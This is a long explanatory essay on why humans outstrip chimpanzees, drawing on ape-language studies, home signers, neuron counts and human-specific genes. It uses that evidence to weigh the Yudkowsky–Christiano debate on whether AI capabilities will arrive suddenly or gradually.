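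But even theorists who give culture most of the credit accept that the remaining difference is large. In *The Human Evolutionary Transition* (2023), Magnus Enquist and two co-authors argue that people learn nearly all their distinctive mental skills from one another. Planer and Tennie (2025), in *Magnus Enquist et al.’s The Human Evolutionary Transition*, note that the book still allows for some biological difference, because apes raised by humans fall far short of us.

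Enquist and his co-authors think humans have only a slightly better mental capacity for representing sequences. Even a slight advantage could matter, because an animal with ten possible actions may need 1,000 attempts to find a particular sequence of three, and a million to find one of six. An animal that can hold a long sequence in mind and copy it avoids this search. Kanzi's difficulties with order and grouping fit this proposal, but they would fit a more general limit on his thinking equally well.

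### People who had to invent a language

Deaf children born to hearing parents sometimes grow up without a language they can use, because they cannot hear speech and nobody around them signs. Most of them invent gestures to communicate with their families, so psychologists call them home signers.

Susan Goldin-Meadow and her colleagues have studied such children since the 1970s. The children settle on stable gestures for objects and actions and combine them in a consistent order, for example naming the thing acted on before the action. They refer to things out of sight and to past events. Their mothers gesture too, but less systematically, so the children cannot simply have copied the structure. A home signer of three or four therefore does several things without a teacher that Nim did not do after years of lessons.

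There is much that home signers do not invent. In 2011 Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues published tests of four deaf adults in Nicaragua who had never learned a conventional language but had jobs and handled money. When they held up fingers to show how many things they had seen, they were accurate up to about three, and close but often wrong beyond that. They made the same kind of error when they only had to lay out as many objects as the experimenter had, which required no communication. Most children in a society with number words can count past three by the time they start school. These adults lived in such a society, used its banknotes and had normal human brains, but had not worked out exact counting for themselves.

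Home signers in Nicaragua began to meet in 1977, when new schools in Managua started bringing deaf children together, eventually several hundred of them. The teachers tried to teach lip-reading and spoken Spanish, with little success. On the playground and on the buses, the children pooled their gestures into a shared system, and younger children who joined in the 1980s turned it into a full language.

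Ann Senghas and her colleagues traced part of this change by asking signers of different ages to describe a cartoon in which a cat rolls down a street. Many of the oldest signers showed the rolling and the descent in one movement, as hearing Nicaraguans did when they gestured while speaking. Signers who had joined the signing community later usually made one sign for rolling and another for going down. Separate signs are more useful because signers can recombine them to describe new events. The children who made this improvement had learned the language from older pupils, so it was an example of cumulative culture, and it took about a decade.

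Jennie Pyers and Senghas also tested whether adults from the first generation of signers could predict what a person with a mistaken belief would do, using a picture task that needed little language. These adults did worse than signers about ten years younger. Two years later, they had learned more signs for thinking and knowing, and their scores had improved. Herrmann and colleagues class understanding other minds among the skills that humans evolved for absorbing culture, but in Nicaragua at least part of that skill seems to have come from the culture.

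Home signers still have culture, since they grow up with cooked food, tools and money, and see what other people do with them. Missing out on language in early childhood may also affect how the brain develops, so some of their difficulties might not be due to missing knowledge alone.

### Why neglected children tell us little

Children who grew up with almost no human company are a possible but imperfect test. The best documented case is Genie, whom the authorities in California found in 1970, when she was thirteen. Her father had kept her tied up in a bedroom for most of her life. She later learned many words but never mastered ordinary English grammar. An earlier case is Victor, a boy of about twelve who came out of the woods in southern France around 1800 and never learned to speak.

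Neither Genie's case nor Victor's shows what a healthy brain does without culture. Genie heard little speech, but she was also beaten and went hungry. Nobody knows whether she had a disability from birth, and Victor's parents may have abandoned him because he had one.

A Romanian experiment shows how much harm neglect itself can do. Researchers in Bucharest randomly assigned young children from institutions to foster families or to continued institutional care. At four and a half, those in foster care had an average IQ of 81 and those left in institutions 73, while local children who had always lived with their families averaged about 109. All the institutional children were surrounded by people who spoke a language and used modern tools, but they lacked attention from a steady caregiver, which children need for reasons besides acquiring knowledge. The same caution applies to apes, and Leavens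 and colleagues complain that comparative psychologists too often attribute the effects of an institutional upbringing to the species.

### Is either ingredient enough?

Years of access to human culture were not enough to take Kanzi, Washoe and Nim past about the level of a two-year-old child, though they learned more about symbols than any wild ape has been seen to learn. Getting further seems to require a human brain, or something that can do the same work.

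A human brain alone is not sufficient either. Four adult home signers in Nicaragua, all employed, did not invent counting, which had to be invented before physics or engineering. A human brain alone does seem to be enough to create a simple system of communication that no ape has produced, even with help. The home signers needed one another to develop anything close to a full language, and then a second group of children who could start from what the first had made.

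Individual humans are probably smarter than chimpanzees even before culture has done much for them, but by far less than a comparison of adults suggests. The histories of apes that learned signs or keyboard symbols are also some evidence against Hanson's view that chimpanzees mainly lack the attention, hands and mouth for copying. Neither signs nor keyboards require a human mouth, and pressing a symbol takes little dexterity. Kanzi learned his first symbols by paying attention to somebody else's lessons. He still could not reliably fetch two things at once, so the remaining obstacle was probably in how his brain handled what he had learned. Tests of behaviour cannot show whether removing that obstacle would take one small change to an ape's brain or several hundred.

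## What changed in the human brain: its size, its design or both?

A shortage of neurons, a difference in how they connect, or both could have kept Kanzi from getting further. Neuroscientists can look for these differences directly by comparing human and chimpanzee brains.

Size is the easiest thing to compare. The table starts with typical brain volumes. The total neurons and energy use come from Suzana Herculano-Houzel's chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013). The figures for the cerebral cortex, the folded outer part of the brain that does much of its complex processing, come from *The uniqueness of the human brain* and *The elephant brain in numbers*, and the ages from *Why did the human brain size evolve?*

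| | Human | Chimpanzee | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain volume | about 1,350 cm³ | about 390 cm³ | 3.5 |
| Neurons in the whole brain | 86 billion | 28 billion | 3.1 |
| Neurons in the cortex | 16 billion | 8 billion | 2 |
| Energy the brain uses each day | 516 kcal | 168 kcal | 3.1 |
| Age when the brain reaches adult size | 5–7 years, or about 12 in recent scans | 2–5 years | – |

The chimpanzee neuron counts are estimates. Herculano-Houzel predicted the total from brain size, and the energy figures are based on 6 kilocalories a day for every billion neurons. The human figures are uncertain too. Three studies of the cortex gave averages between 10 and 21 billion neurons, and some people had twice as many as others.

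Yudkowsky's "around four times" is therefore a little high, although rounded brain weights of 1.5 kg and 400 g would give 3.75. If scale explains the human leap, a lower ratio means that each extra neuron must have contributed more to it.

Connections between neurons may have multiplied more than the neurons did. Lancaster (2024), in *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution*, cites an estimate that human cortical neurons have four times as many spines, the tiny bumps where most of these connections form. With twice as many neurons, humans would then have eight times as many connections. Herculano-Houzel cites evidence that connections are about equally dense in all species, in which case their number grew only in proportion to brain volume. The wide gap between these estimates complicates comparisons with AI, because connections are the closest thing in a brain to a language model's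 parameters.

### An ordinary primate brain, only larger

Herculano-Houzel's laboratory counts neurons by breaking brain tissue down into a liquid of free-floating cell nuclei. After studying more than thirty species, her group found that the number of neurons increases with brain size at different rates in different kinds of mammals. A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons as another is about 35 times larger, because its neurons are also bigger, while the same increase in neurons makes a primate brain only 10 or 11 times larger. A rodent brain weighing as much as ours would have about 12 billion neurons, a seventh of what we have.

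Humans have about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of that size. The share of neurons in the cortex and the ratio of neurons to other cells are also ordinary. So chimpanzees also have the efficient packing that sets us apart from a giant rodent. Herculano-Houzel suggests that our abilities may come simply from our very large number of neurons. Yudkowsky's institute interviewed her about this work in *Suzana Herculano-Houzel on cognitive ability and brain size* (2014), a year after he wrote that the difference between humans and chimpanzees was mostly in the algorithms.

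She had also predicted, wrongly, that people would have more neurons than any other animal. She and her colleagues counted 257 billion in an African elephant, three times as many as a person has. Nearly all of these were in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement, and the elephant's cortex had only 5.6 billion, fewer than a chimpanzee's. The number of neurons in the cortex might still explain our abilities, but Heidi Mortensen and colleagues estimated in 2014 that the long-finned pilot whale has 37 billion there, over twice as many as a person. This suggests that having many neurons is not enough to start a technological culture, though it doesn't show that neurons are unimportant, because whales have no hands.

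The neuron counts also help quantify the objection to Yudkowsky that a poor diet, rather than a lack of better algorithms, may have kept early brains small. Herculano-Houzel calculates that the 60 billion neurons our ancestors gained use an extra 360 kilocalories a day, which an ape would struggle to find on a raw diet. In her view, cooking made much of the later growth possible. She estimates from fossil skulls that *Australopithecus* and its close relatives had 27 to 35 billion neurons, *Homo erectus* 62 billion, and Neanderthals about as many as living people.

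These neuron counts cannot show whether the wiring changed, because turning the brain tissue into liquid destroys the wiring. Two brains could have the same number of neurons but quite different connections. Size itself also affects the connections. In larger primate brains, a smaller share of cortical neurons sends fibres to distant areas, and by Herculano-Houzel's formula, doubling the number of neurons reduces that share by about a tenth. A bigger brain is therefore more locally connected even if evolution has not selected for different wiring. A living brain may not be able to get bigger without some change in its design.

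### More capacity, or a better memory for order?

Psychologists have proposed changes general enough to fit a larger brain of much the same design. Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi argued in 2024 that human intelligence came from an overall increase in how much information the brain can process, rather than from any single new faculty. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Rethinking What Makes Human Intelligence Unique*, they reviewed work on simple tasks and found that people did better than other animals on virtually all of them. For example, people can use a wide range of symbols and tools, while animals may grasp only a few, and children learn to recognise images much faster than other primates do. Their paper also shows mathematically that a small difference in memory can produce a large difference in ability.

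Grammar illustrates how this could work, although the example is not theirs. Suppose understanding a sentence means joining neighbouring words into pairs, then joining those pairs with their neighbours, until everything is connected. There are five ways to do this with four words and 429 with eight. Someone who can hold eight words in mind instead of four has twice the memory but can distinguish about 86 times as many structures.

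In tests, toddlers only matched chimpanzees on physical problems. That result and Ayumu's memory for numerals are hard to reconcile with the claim that people are better at virtually everything. Adults have spent years learning symbols and ways of grouping information, so some of their capacity may come from culture. *What Makes Us Smart?* (2023) goes further and attributes human brilliance to sharing information in communities instead of to innate brainpower.

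Another objection is anatomical. *A human-specific microRNA controls the timing of excitatory synaptogenesis*, published in 2026, describes the growth of the human brain as only the expected scaling, which does not correlate with cognition. Other researchers disagree about the correlation. Herculano-Houzel cites a comparison of primate species in which absolute brain size predicted performance best, and larger-brained gorillas outperformed capuchin monkeys, whose brains are large only relative to their bodies.

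Enquist and his co-authors, Stefano Ghirlanda and Johan Lind, propose a narrower change, in which humans became slightly better at handling sequences. They think animals can build quite long sequences of actions by learning backwards from a reward. A chimpanzee that finds an open termite mound and eats the termites comes to value the opening, and can then learn how to make one. People can also collect information that has no immediate use, organise it into a mental model, and try out sequences in their heads. This takes time and effort, and an inaccurate model leads to mistakes. In their view, thinking this way became worthwhile when the improved ability to handle sequences coincided with longer childhoods among adults who had a lot to teach.

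Planer and Tennie raise several objections. Baboons react differently to recordings of quarrels within a family and quarrels between families. They seem to combine rank and kinship in one mental model, so such models may not be uniquely human. Some untrained songbirds copy sequences of notes they would not otherwise have sung, which suggests that the ability to copy sequences can evolve. Enquist and his co-authors instead think people learned true imitation from their culture. The book has very little on how animals learn nested structures, such as a phrase inside a sentence. Longer childhoods with more helpers probably began around the time of *Homo erectus*, perhaps a million years before the first clear signs of cumulative culture.

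The two theories are difficult to test against each other because remembering a longer sequence also takes more capacity. Enquist and his co-authors do not tie their proposal to a particular circuit, so anatomists have no specific circuit to look for.

### Why a small genetic difference can matter

A percentage of shared DNA counts every letter of the genome equally, although some letters have far larger effects than others. This is a problem for Skeptic's view, in Yudkowsky's dialogue, that an animal sharing 95% of our genome should be 95% as good as us. Lancaster puts the difference between humans and other apes at about 4%, which amounts to more than 35 million single-letter changes, plus many longer stretches that have moved, appeared or disappeared. Most of these probably have nothing to do with the brain, but a mutation in a single gene, CDK5RAP2, can shrink a developing brain by about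 as much as the difference between ours and a chimpanzee's. Mice and rats differ by more than 20%, yet live fairly similar lives.

A small change early in growth can have a large effect. If the founder cells of the cortex all divide once more before they begin making neurons, the cortex could end up with twice as many neurons. Researchers cannot study ape embryos for this purpose, so they grow organoids, small clumps of brain tissue, from human and ape stem cells. The founder cells in human organoids multiplied for longer than those in chimpanzee and gorilla organoids. The researchers could reproduce this difference by altering the activity of one gene, ZEB2.

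Some of the candidate genes exist only in humans, because a stretch of our ancestors' DNA was accidentally duplicated and the copy took on its own function. The table gives Lancaster's account of the evidence for three of them. The last column draws on a database of 76,215 genomes from healthy people.

| Human-specific gene | In cells and organoids | In animals | In people |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOTCH2NL (several copies) | Removing two copies made stem cells turn into neurons too early | Extra activity multiplied stem cells in the developing mouse cortex | Nobody lacks the copy called NOTCH2NLA, but some people lack others |
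| ARHGAP11B | Multiplied a type of stem cell | Slightly enlarged the marmoset brain and gave it a new fold | Some people lack it |
| SRGAP2C | Slowed the maturing of mouse neurons | Slowed maturing and made connections denser in mice | Some people lack it |

The evidence is strongest for NOTCH2NL. Real and colleagues (2026), in *Genetic diversity and regulatory features of human-specific NOTCH2NL duplications*, compared 70 human and 12 ape genome sequences and found NOTCH2NLA in every human genome. They date the working copies to between 2.2 and 3.7 million years ago, before most of the growth in human brains. The genes lie in an unstable region of chromosome 1. Among people with disorders caused by changes there, 72% of those missing a piece of the region have unusually small heads, and 42% of those with an extra piece have unusually large ones. The region contains other genes, however,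 so this doesn't prove that NOTCH2NL causes the differences in head size.

These genes may also work together. In *A dyad of human-specific NBPF14 and NOTCH2NLB orchestrates cortical progenitor abundance*, Eşiyok, Liutikaite and colleagues (2025) introduced two of them into embryonic mouse brains and chimpanzee organoids. One enlarged the pool of founder cells, the other moved more of their daughter cells on to the next stage, and together they did both. Yet NOTCH2NLB is one of the genes that some healthy people lack. Another copy may do its job in those people, but NOTCH2NLB can hardly be the single missing gear that Yudkowsky's Believer had in mind, and neither can ARHGAP11B or SRGAP2C.

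The marmosets that received ARHGAP11B were fetuses, so nobody could test whether the gene made them more intelligent. The gene also added neurons only to the upper layers of their cortex, whereas the layers of the human cortex have the same proportions as those of other apes. *Duplicate, diversify, repeat* (Egyes and Gokhman, 2026) still describes the genetic changes behind the expansion of the cortex as poorly understood.

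Most of the genetic evidence so far concerns genes that increase the number of neurons. In the terms of the AI debate, NOTCH2NL would be a design change in DNA that changed the brain's scale.

### A slower timetable

SRGAP2C instead affects how quickly neurons mature. *Exploring the singularity of human neurons* reports that synapses, the connections between neurons, take about 5 to 10 years to form in people, compared with months in macaques and weeks in mice. Children's brains are therefore still forming much of their wiring while the children learn to talk and use tools.

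Part of this slowness comes from the neurons themselves. Human neurons transplanted into rodents still matured at their usual slow pace. In a comparison with transplanted chimpanzee neurons, the human neurons grew branches more slowly at first but ended up with more complex branching. Other experiments have made human neurons mature faster by changing how they produce energy, but these compared human neurons only with those of mice, so the mechanism may be common to all primates.

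There is some evidence that SRGAP2C affects learning. Ewoud Schmidt and colleagues reported in 2021 that mice with the gene had more connections between cortical areas and were better at learning a task that required them to tell sensations apart. Such a task is very different from language, and the evidence in people is weaker because some healthy people have no working copy of the gene. *The effect of human-specific genetic variants on neuronal spinogenesis* lists several other human-specific variants whose effects on connections are unknown.

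Slower maturation probably counts as a change in architecture, since it affects how the brain learns. But it also prolongs helplessness, which would be a drawback for an animal living alone. It makes most sense in a species whose young have a lot to learn from others, and many of these researchers explain it that way.

### A stronger path for language

The clearest differences in wiring involve the arcuate fascicle, a bundle of fibres that links language areas in the front and side of the human brain. One branch reaches the upper part of the temporal lobe and helps people repeat what they hear. A lower branch reaches the middle temporal gyrus and supports word meaning and grammar. Until recently, most researchers thought only humans had the lower branch.

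In *Long arcuate fascicle in wild and captive chimpanzees*, Becker, Eichner and colleagues (2025) scanned the brains of 20 chimpanzees that had died in the wild, in sanctuaries or in zoos, using diffusion MRI, which infers the routes of fibres from the movement of water. They detected the lower branch in all 20 with a standard statistical method, and in eight with a stricter method in which they traced the fibres themselves. But the branch was weak in chimpanzees. On the left side, the upper branch was about 14 times stronger than the lower one, while in humans the lower branch was about six times stronger than the upper. Becker and colleagues conclude that evolution strengthened a connection that already existed.

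The researchers do not know what the lower branch of the tract does in chimpanzees. It was stronger on the left, as it usually is in people, in eight of nine zoo chimpanzees but only two of six wild ones. There were too few animals to test whether this difference was due to chance. If living around people can alter the tract in a chimpanzee, a lifetime of talking may alter it in a human. Some of the difference between the species would then be a result of language as well as a cause of it.

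Other areas changed as well. In *Connectivity Profile and Function of Uniquely Human Cortical Areas*, Bryant, Camilleri and colleagues (2025) described each point on the cortex by its links to 18 major fibre bundles, then looked for the closest match in chimpanzees and macaques. The human points without a good match were mostly in the temporal and parietal lobes, at the side and towards the back of the brain, in areas that people use for language and for thinking about others. Another cluster of these points was towards the top of the frontal lobe. Overall, though, the results count against the common idea, which Yudkowsky partly shared, that the special part of the human brain is the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead.

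Bryant and colleagues found no sign of the arcuate's lower branch in chimpanzees, probably because Becker's scans were up to 46 times more detailed than theirs. Both teams agree the connection is far stronger in people. An interviewee in Scientific American's *What's Special, Or Not, About Human Brain Anatomy* likewise says long-range wiring seems to have changed most, but that humans have no major fibre bundle that other primates lack.

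### Did culture need a bigger brain or a new kind of thinking?

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, has argued since 2015 that the brain is a general-purpose learning machine and that all mammals share its basic architecture. He thinks language and culture set humans apart, and that these required a brain with very many synapses. He estimates that a human brain gets perhaps ten times as much effective training as a chimpanzee's. The human brain is three times as large and learns for twice as long, which accounts for a factor of six and leaves less than a factor of two for better architecture.

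Cannell thinks the far greater gain was in what people could learn from, because culture gives each child a condensed version of earlier people's experience, and that inheritance can grow with the population. He regards the change as a one-time threshold.

Cannell's opponents think that humans also gained a core of general thinking. One critic accepted that most of the brain's procedures are learned and that culture was necessary, but argued that a brain can learn a procedure for reasoning about anything only with certain combinations of architecture, scale and experience. He gave addition as an example, since people who understand it do not need to memorise every sum. Cannell replied that most people are taught a small table of single-digit sums and a short routine for longer numbers, and memorise both.

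The Nicaraguan adults who had never worked out exact counting support Cannell's view of arithmetic. Home sign is a problem for him, because deaf children invent it without a teacher and no ape has matched it even after years of lessons. He could still attribute this difference to brain size. Another critic asked why, if growth from a chimpanzee-sized brain to a human-sized one made language possible, further growth would not make possible something equally important. Cannell expected a larger system to gain new skills and knowledge, but not to undergo another change as profound as the one in what humans could learn from. He did not rule out such a change, but he rejected the idea that a larger brain would automatically produce it.

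Measurements of the brain fit his account fairly well, but he is too dismissive of design. He has said that, apart from scale, human brains have no architectural advance worth mentioning over those of our primate ancestors. However, one language pathway went from being much the weaker branch to being much the stronger one, which seems to count as such an advance.

### Does "architecture" name anything in the brain?

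Anatomists have not found a part of the brain that only humans have. Other primates have counterparts of the main language areas. The human cortex has the same layers as an ape's, in the same proportions, and seems to have grown by adding more of the repeating units that run through those layers. Researchers have proposed several uniquely human types of neuron, but later found the best known of them in other mammals. One team compared cells from the prefrontal cortex of humans and other primates and found just one type, an immune cell, in humans alone.

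Evidence from birds suggests that the brain's overall layout may matter less than one would think. Crows and parrots pack neurons even more densely than primates do, and some of them use tools, although the part of their brain that corresponds to the primate cortex is arranged in clusters instead of six layers. AI Impacts' *investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* proposes using birds as a test, because if primates did much better than birds with the same number of neurons, the primate layout would probably be part of the reason. The comparison is difficult because no test measures intelligence well in both groups.

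Neuroscientists have found a change in the relative strength of existing connections in the human brain and a longer period of development. Both count as architecture in the broad sense, but an AI engineer would more likely call them settings and reserve "architecture" for a design such as the transformer, which underlies modern language models and processes information differently from earlier designs.

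Yudkowsky claimed that the difference between humans and chimpanzees is almost certainly algorithmic, but there is little evidence for or against this. Nobody has shown that human neurons adjust their connections by a different rule from a chimpanzee's, but counting cells and tracing fibres would not reveal such a rule. Anatomy therefore can't independently support his view or refute it. Lancaster expects researchers to learn more by editing human genes into ape cells at their natural place in the genome. Such experiments could show which genes enlarged the cortex or slowed its development, but not whether an ape with those genes could learn a language.

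## Would the leap have been sudden if evolution had been aiming at it?

Whatever changed in the human brain, natural selection was not selecting apes for engineering ability. Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) argued that this may be why the leap looks so sudden, and that AI should therefore develop differently. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* presents Christiano as Hanson's successor on the gradualist side, but Christiano's argument doesn't require culture to explain the leap.

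A chimpanzee leaves more offspring if it finds food, avoids leopards and competes well with rivals. It gains little from a talent for designing technology, doing science or helping its group's knowledge accumulate. These talents must overlap somewhat with the ones a chimpanzee needs, or humans would never have evolved. But Christiano thinks the overlap is small enough that some simple change to a chimpanzee might enormously improve its talent for technology, science and accumulating knowledge. Such a change could have gone unselected for millions of years because it brought the animal no advantage. Once our ancestors' way of life made these talents useful, the talents could have improved very quickly.

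Christiano's general rule is that a process of improvement gradually changes what it is aimed at, while other things can change suddenly. Human evolution roughly fits this rule, since brains grew over millions of years while technology took off only at the end.

AI developers want useful systems at every stage, so if a simple change made their systems much more useful, they would have a reason to make it early. Christiano writes that "chimps are nearly useless because they aren't optimized to be useful". He expects an AI at a comparable stage to be much better at useful work than a chimpanzee, because developers would have designed it for that work.

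Gradual progress can still be very fast. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. In 2021 he described the most extreme course he found plausible, in which AI output doubles about once a year while people do the research, then in six months once AI takes over the research, then in three months. If the times kept halving, all the doublings after AI took over the research would together fit into one year.

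### Why a benefit to the group does little for a gene

Culture eventually made humans dominant, but Christiano argues that selection did not favour it sooner because selection cannot favour a trait for what it will do for distant descendants. He adds that selection acts on individuals, who "barely benefit at all" from passing on what they know.

Suppose, for example, that a gene makes an ape spend time demonstrating skills to 20 companions. Each companion has 1% more surviving offspring as a result, while the demonstrator has 2% fewer because it has less time to feed. The companions gain 20% in total, far more than the demonstrator loses. But they benefit whether or not they carry the gene, so carriers leave fewer surviving offspring than the others and the gene tends to disappear. If the companions were the demonstrator's half-siblings, each would have a one in four chance of carrying the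 same gene. Copies of the gene would then gain 5% in total and lose 2%, so the gene could spread.

Learners do not face this obstacle, because an ape that copies well keeps the benefit. The argument is therefore a better explanation of why apes might not teach or share information than of why they imitate badly. Chimpanzees' poor scores at learning from a demonstration need another explanation, perhaps that wild chimpanzees have had too little worth copying.

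### Ngo's two questions

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, examined the argument in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He focused on culture because most intellectual work is absorbing and building on other people's knowledge. He divided the argument into two questions: whether simple changes to chimpanzees or other animals would make them much better at accumulating culture, and whether people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AIs. He put the probability of a yes at 50% for the first and 30% for the second, though he admitted that both were hard to pin down.

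Ngo thinks chimpanzees have fairly good general and social skills but seriously lack cultural ones, such as language, imitation and teaching. He believes no nonhuman animal has even a rudimentary language, including parrots, which can form words, so the lack of a suitable mouth, which Hanson had mentioned, can't be the whole explanation. Ngo considers three other explanations and estimates how likely each is to be the most important.

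| Why other animals lack advanced culture | Ngo's credence | What it suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|
| It is not very useful without near-human general and social skills | 40% | Usefulness may jump once those skills are in place |
| Selection did not directly favour it | 45% | Progress may be smoother when developers aim at it |
| It is too complex for such animals to evolve | 15% | An important skill may arrive quickly once its prerequisites exist |

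Lewis and Laland found that small gains in copying accuracy can greatly increase cultural accumulation, which supports the 40% explanation. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar's idea that brains grew to cope with larger social groups also supports it, because culture may be much more useful in a large group than in a small one.

Ngo has doubts about the explanation he rates highest. Language is useless to a speaker without a listener, and listeners need some protection against lies, so selection might well not have favoured it. But animals have evolved other kinds of altruism despite such problems, often starting among relatives, and the biologist Kevin Laland suggests that language began the same way. Ngo finds it hard to believe that early culture would have helped chimpanzees even more than altruism did and yet never appeared. He still gives this explanation 45% because he can imagine chimpanzees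 acquiring useful cultural skills after a few thousand years of strong artificial selection.

To support the explanation from complexity, Ngo points to the sophisticated way human infants acquire language. If that ability depended on earlier improvements in general thinking, chimpanzees may have been many steps away from it.

### Would people have missed it too?

Ngo is more doubtful about the developers, because people can fail to think of a simple idea, or the leading researchers in a field can dismiss it. His example is *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert about the limits of simple neural networks. AI researchers largely dismissed the approach after the book came out, and neural networks took decades to become the basis of most AI. Ngo also suspects that someone who had never seen an animal learn from others would not have predicted how much this ability would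 help chimpanzees.

Christiano can reply that sudden jumps are rare in the history of technology even though people have overlooked big ideas in many fields. Ngo thinks AI may be different because training, not an engineer, sets most of the details of a modern system. Developers understand those details poorly, so they may find it harder to see which large change is missing. Computing power also keeps getting cheaper. If a new idea mainly saves computing power, steady growth in computing will smooth out the gaps between ideas. But if an idea makes every unit of computing more productive, discovering it later causes a bigger jump, because researchers will have far more computing to use it on.

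Developers may also be unable to train directly for what they want. Ngo's example is GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, which OpenAI trained to predict text in the hope that the skills it acquired would carry over to other work. An AI trained this way could make sudden gains in abilities that nobody had measured, much as our ancestors did. Christiano accepted that this often happens within a single training run, but he thought it didn't happen across the whole field, where people compare many systems and keep the useful ones. Ngo found Christiano's view plausible for the past but was less sure about the future.

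In *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, a discussion of Ngo's essay, Rohin Shah thought it obvious that such changes existed. Without them, he reasoned, humans would not have evolved, unless one extraordinarily lucky mutation had altered fifty things at once. He thought the question was whether people would miss such changes.

Ngo defined a simple change as one that about 100,000 years of moderate selection for culture could produce. He also proposed a thought experiment in which someone breeds monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation. Shah expected the monkeys to progress much more continuously than our ancestors did, if the breeder could reward early signs of intelligence and culture. Ngo leaned slightly towards expecting a jump like the one our ancestors made.

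Shah compared evolution to a physics student who has to learn abstract algebra for a research project. The student learns it quickly because they already know a lot of mathematics. Their ability in algebra would leap, but their ability in physics, which they had been working on all along, would rise steadily. Shah thought the leap was weak evidence of how the student would have progressed if they had studied algebra from the beginning. He added that developers don't need to be smarter than evolution for progress to be smooth, as long as they keep judging their systems by usefulness.

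His comparison is a good answer to the claim that abilities must arrive in jumps, but a weaker one to Ngo's worry about neglected ideas, because a student can spend years trying to learn algebra from the wrong textbook.

### Yudkowsky's replies

In September 2021 Yudkowsky wrote objections to Christiano's essay in an online chat as he read it, and the two argued about it for several weeks. Yudkowsky complained that Christiano had shown only that AI might differ from evolution, and had then treated smooth progress as the default. He wanted an account of which curves produced the human leap and how they would change once people did the designing.

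His main objection was that the human case is evidence about the range of possible minds, whatever selection favored at the time. Natural selection changes a species a few genes at a time. If humans gained abilities in so many new areas at once, then a fairly small addition to a chimpanzee-like mind must be enough to make it far more general, and an AI project might find a similar one.

Yudkowsky is right that Christiano's argument does not rule out this possibility. It is less clear how much a single AI could gain from such an addition, because much of what humans can do, including exact counting, came from accumulated knowledge.

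Christiano argued that if an AI that can learn almost anything is very valuable, developers will accept a slower or more expensive system to get one early. It would then appear while AI was still weak in other ways, and its first effects would be modest. Yudkowsky called this "very plausibly true" but thought it was not enough, because developers could soon run the same design with a hundred times more computing power. The design might also start with abilities the first humans lacked, such as writing code.

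They also disagreed about whether investors would back the right kind of AI. Yudkowsky imagined replacing natural selection with a businesslike owner of cheetahs who can copy any rival's success. The owner wants speed, so he studies falcons and ignores humans. Humans cannot outrun a cheetah until they build machines, and by then it is too late for him to compete. Similarly, companies might spend heavily on profitable robots while a small team elsewhere worked on the design that mattered. Yudkowsky pointed out that the Wright brothers also developed their aeroplane outside the main spending on transport.

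Christiano thought the comparison left out the most important use of AI. A general AI would become valuable once it could help engineers design robots or better AI, well before it made a better robot itself. He expected mediocre systems to do this for years before a takeoff and to attract enormous investment. Evolution had nothing similar, because a slightly cleverer ape could not help design the next one. Christiano conceded that human evolution looked more like Yudkowsky's picture in how completely the winner took over. But he thought the nearest competitors had been tens of millions of years behind, and that companies, unlike species, can pool their money and staff.

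Christiano guessed that humans differ from chimpanzees mainly in having more neurons. Yudkowsky replied that elephants or large dinosaurs should then have evolved human-level intelligence first, because extra neurons would have used a smaller share of their food. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster, answered that extra intelligence may have helped most animals survive only slightly better, in which case selection would have increased it slowly even if intelligence depended only on brain size.

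Christiano also extrapolated from the relation between brain size and ability among living people. He estimated that a person with a chimpanzee-sized brain would have an IQ of about 40, which he thought roughly matched the difference between humans and chimpanzees after allowing for some adaptations to culture. Yudkowsky objected that most people with an IQ of 40 have damaged brains, not scaled-down ones. The extrapolation also goes far beyond the normal range of human brain sizes, so it shows at most that size could explain much of the gap.

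### Which premise does the work?

Christiano needs only the claim about evolution to weaken Yudkowsky's evidence. He noted that the plausibility of his explanation limits how much the chimpanzee comparison should change our minds. Suppose someone is 20% confident that intelligence inherently advances in jumps, and thinks something like the human leap was certain if it does. If they also think such a leap had a 50% chance of happening under smooth progress, because selection was aiming elsewhere, the leap should raise their confidence only to 33%. If they put that chance at 10%, their confidence should rise to 71%. Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, also rejects the inference from human evolution to AI, but on different grounds.

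Predicting smooth progress in AI is harder, and Christiano needs the claim about developers to do it. One commenter on Ngo's essay multiplied his two estimates, got a 15% chance that both answers were yes, and suggested that Ngo should be 85% confident in Yudkowsky's argument. But others pointed out that a yes to the first question could support Yudkowsky, because if a simple change transformed apes, one might also transform an AI. Such a change is reassuring only if developers find it early, before they have much computing power to combine it with, so the argument depends mostly on how thoroughly they search.

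The 2021 exchange produced some evidence about this from game-playing programs. Yudkowsky suggested that EfficientZero, a new system that learned Atari games from far less play than earlier systems, had refuted Christiano's view. When the improvement turned out to be perhaps fourfold over two years, he conceded that it was ordinary progress. Go was a better example for Yudkowsky. Christiano's best guess was that DeepMind's AlphaZero was about ten years ahead of the trend in Go programs, and he attributed this to how little earlier developers had spent on the problem. So aiming at a goal may produce smooth progress only if enough people are working on it. Christiano expected a great many people to be working towards powerful AI, whereas Yudkowsky thought the decisive work might happen in a neglected part of the field.

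The argument applies equally whether culture or brain architecture produced the leap. Evolution could have failed to select for a change in wiring or a change in how apes taught their young, and either could then have had sudden effects. Whether the intermediate steps were useful matters more. If a little more culture would have helped apes a little, a patient breeder could have produced a steady rise. If culture brings almost no benefit until copying is accurate enough, the benefit would jump even for a breeder who was aiming at it.

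Ngo mentions a reason to expect AI progress to be smoother than evolution even in that case. An animal has to do everything it needs to survive, while people can supply the abilities an AI still lacks, so an incomplete AI can be useful. Yudkowsky's counterexample was a self-driving car that handles 99% of road situations, which he considered almost worthless. But nobody may be ready to take over the car in the other 1%, whereas a programmer can correct code an AI has written before running it. Incomplete AI should therefore be most useful in work that people can check and finish, which includes much of AI research.

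## Did culture release learning that evolution had been throwing away?

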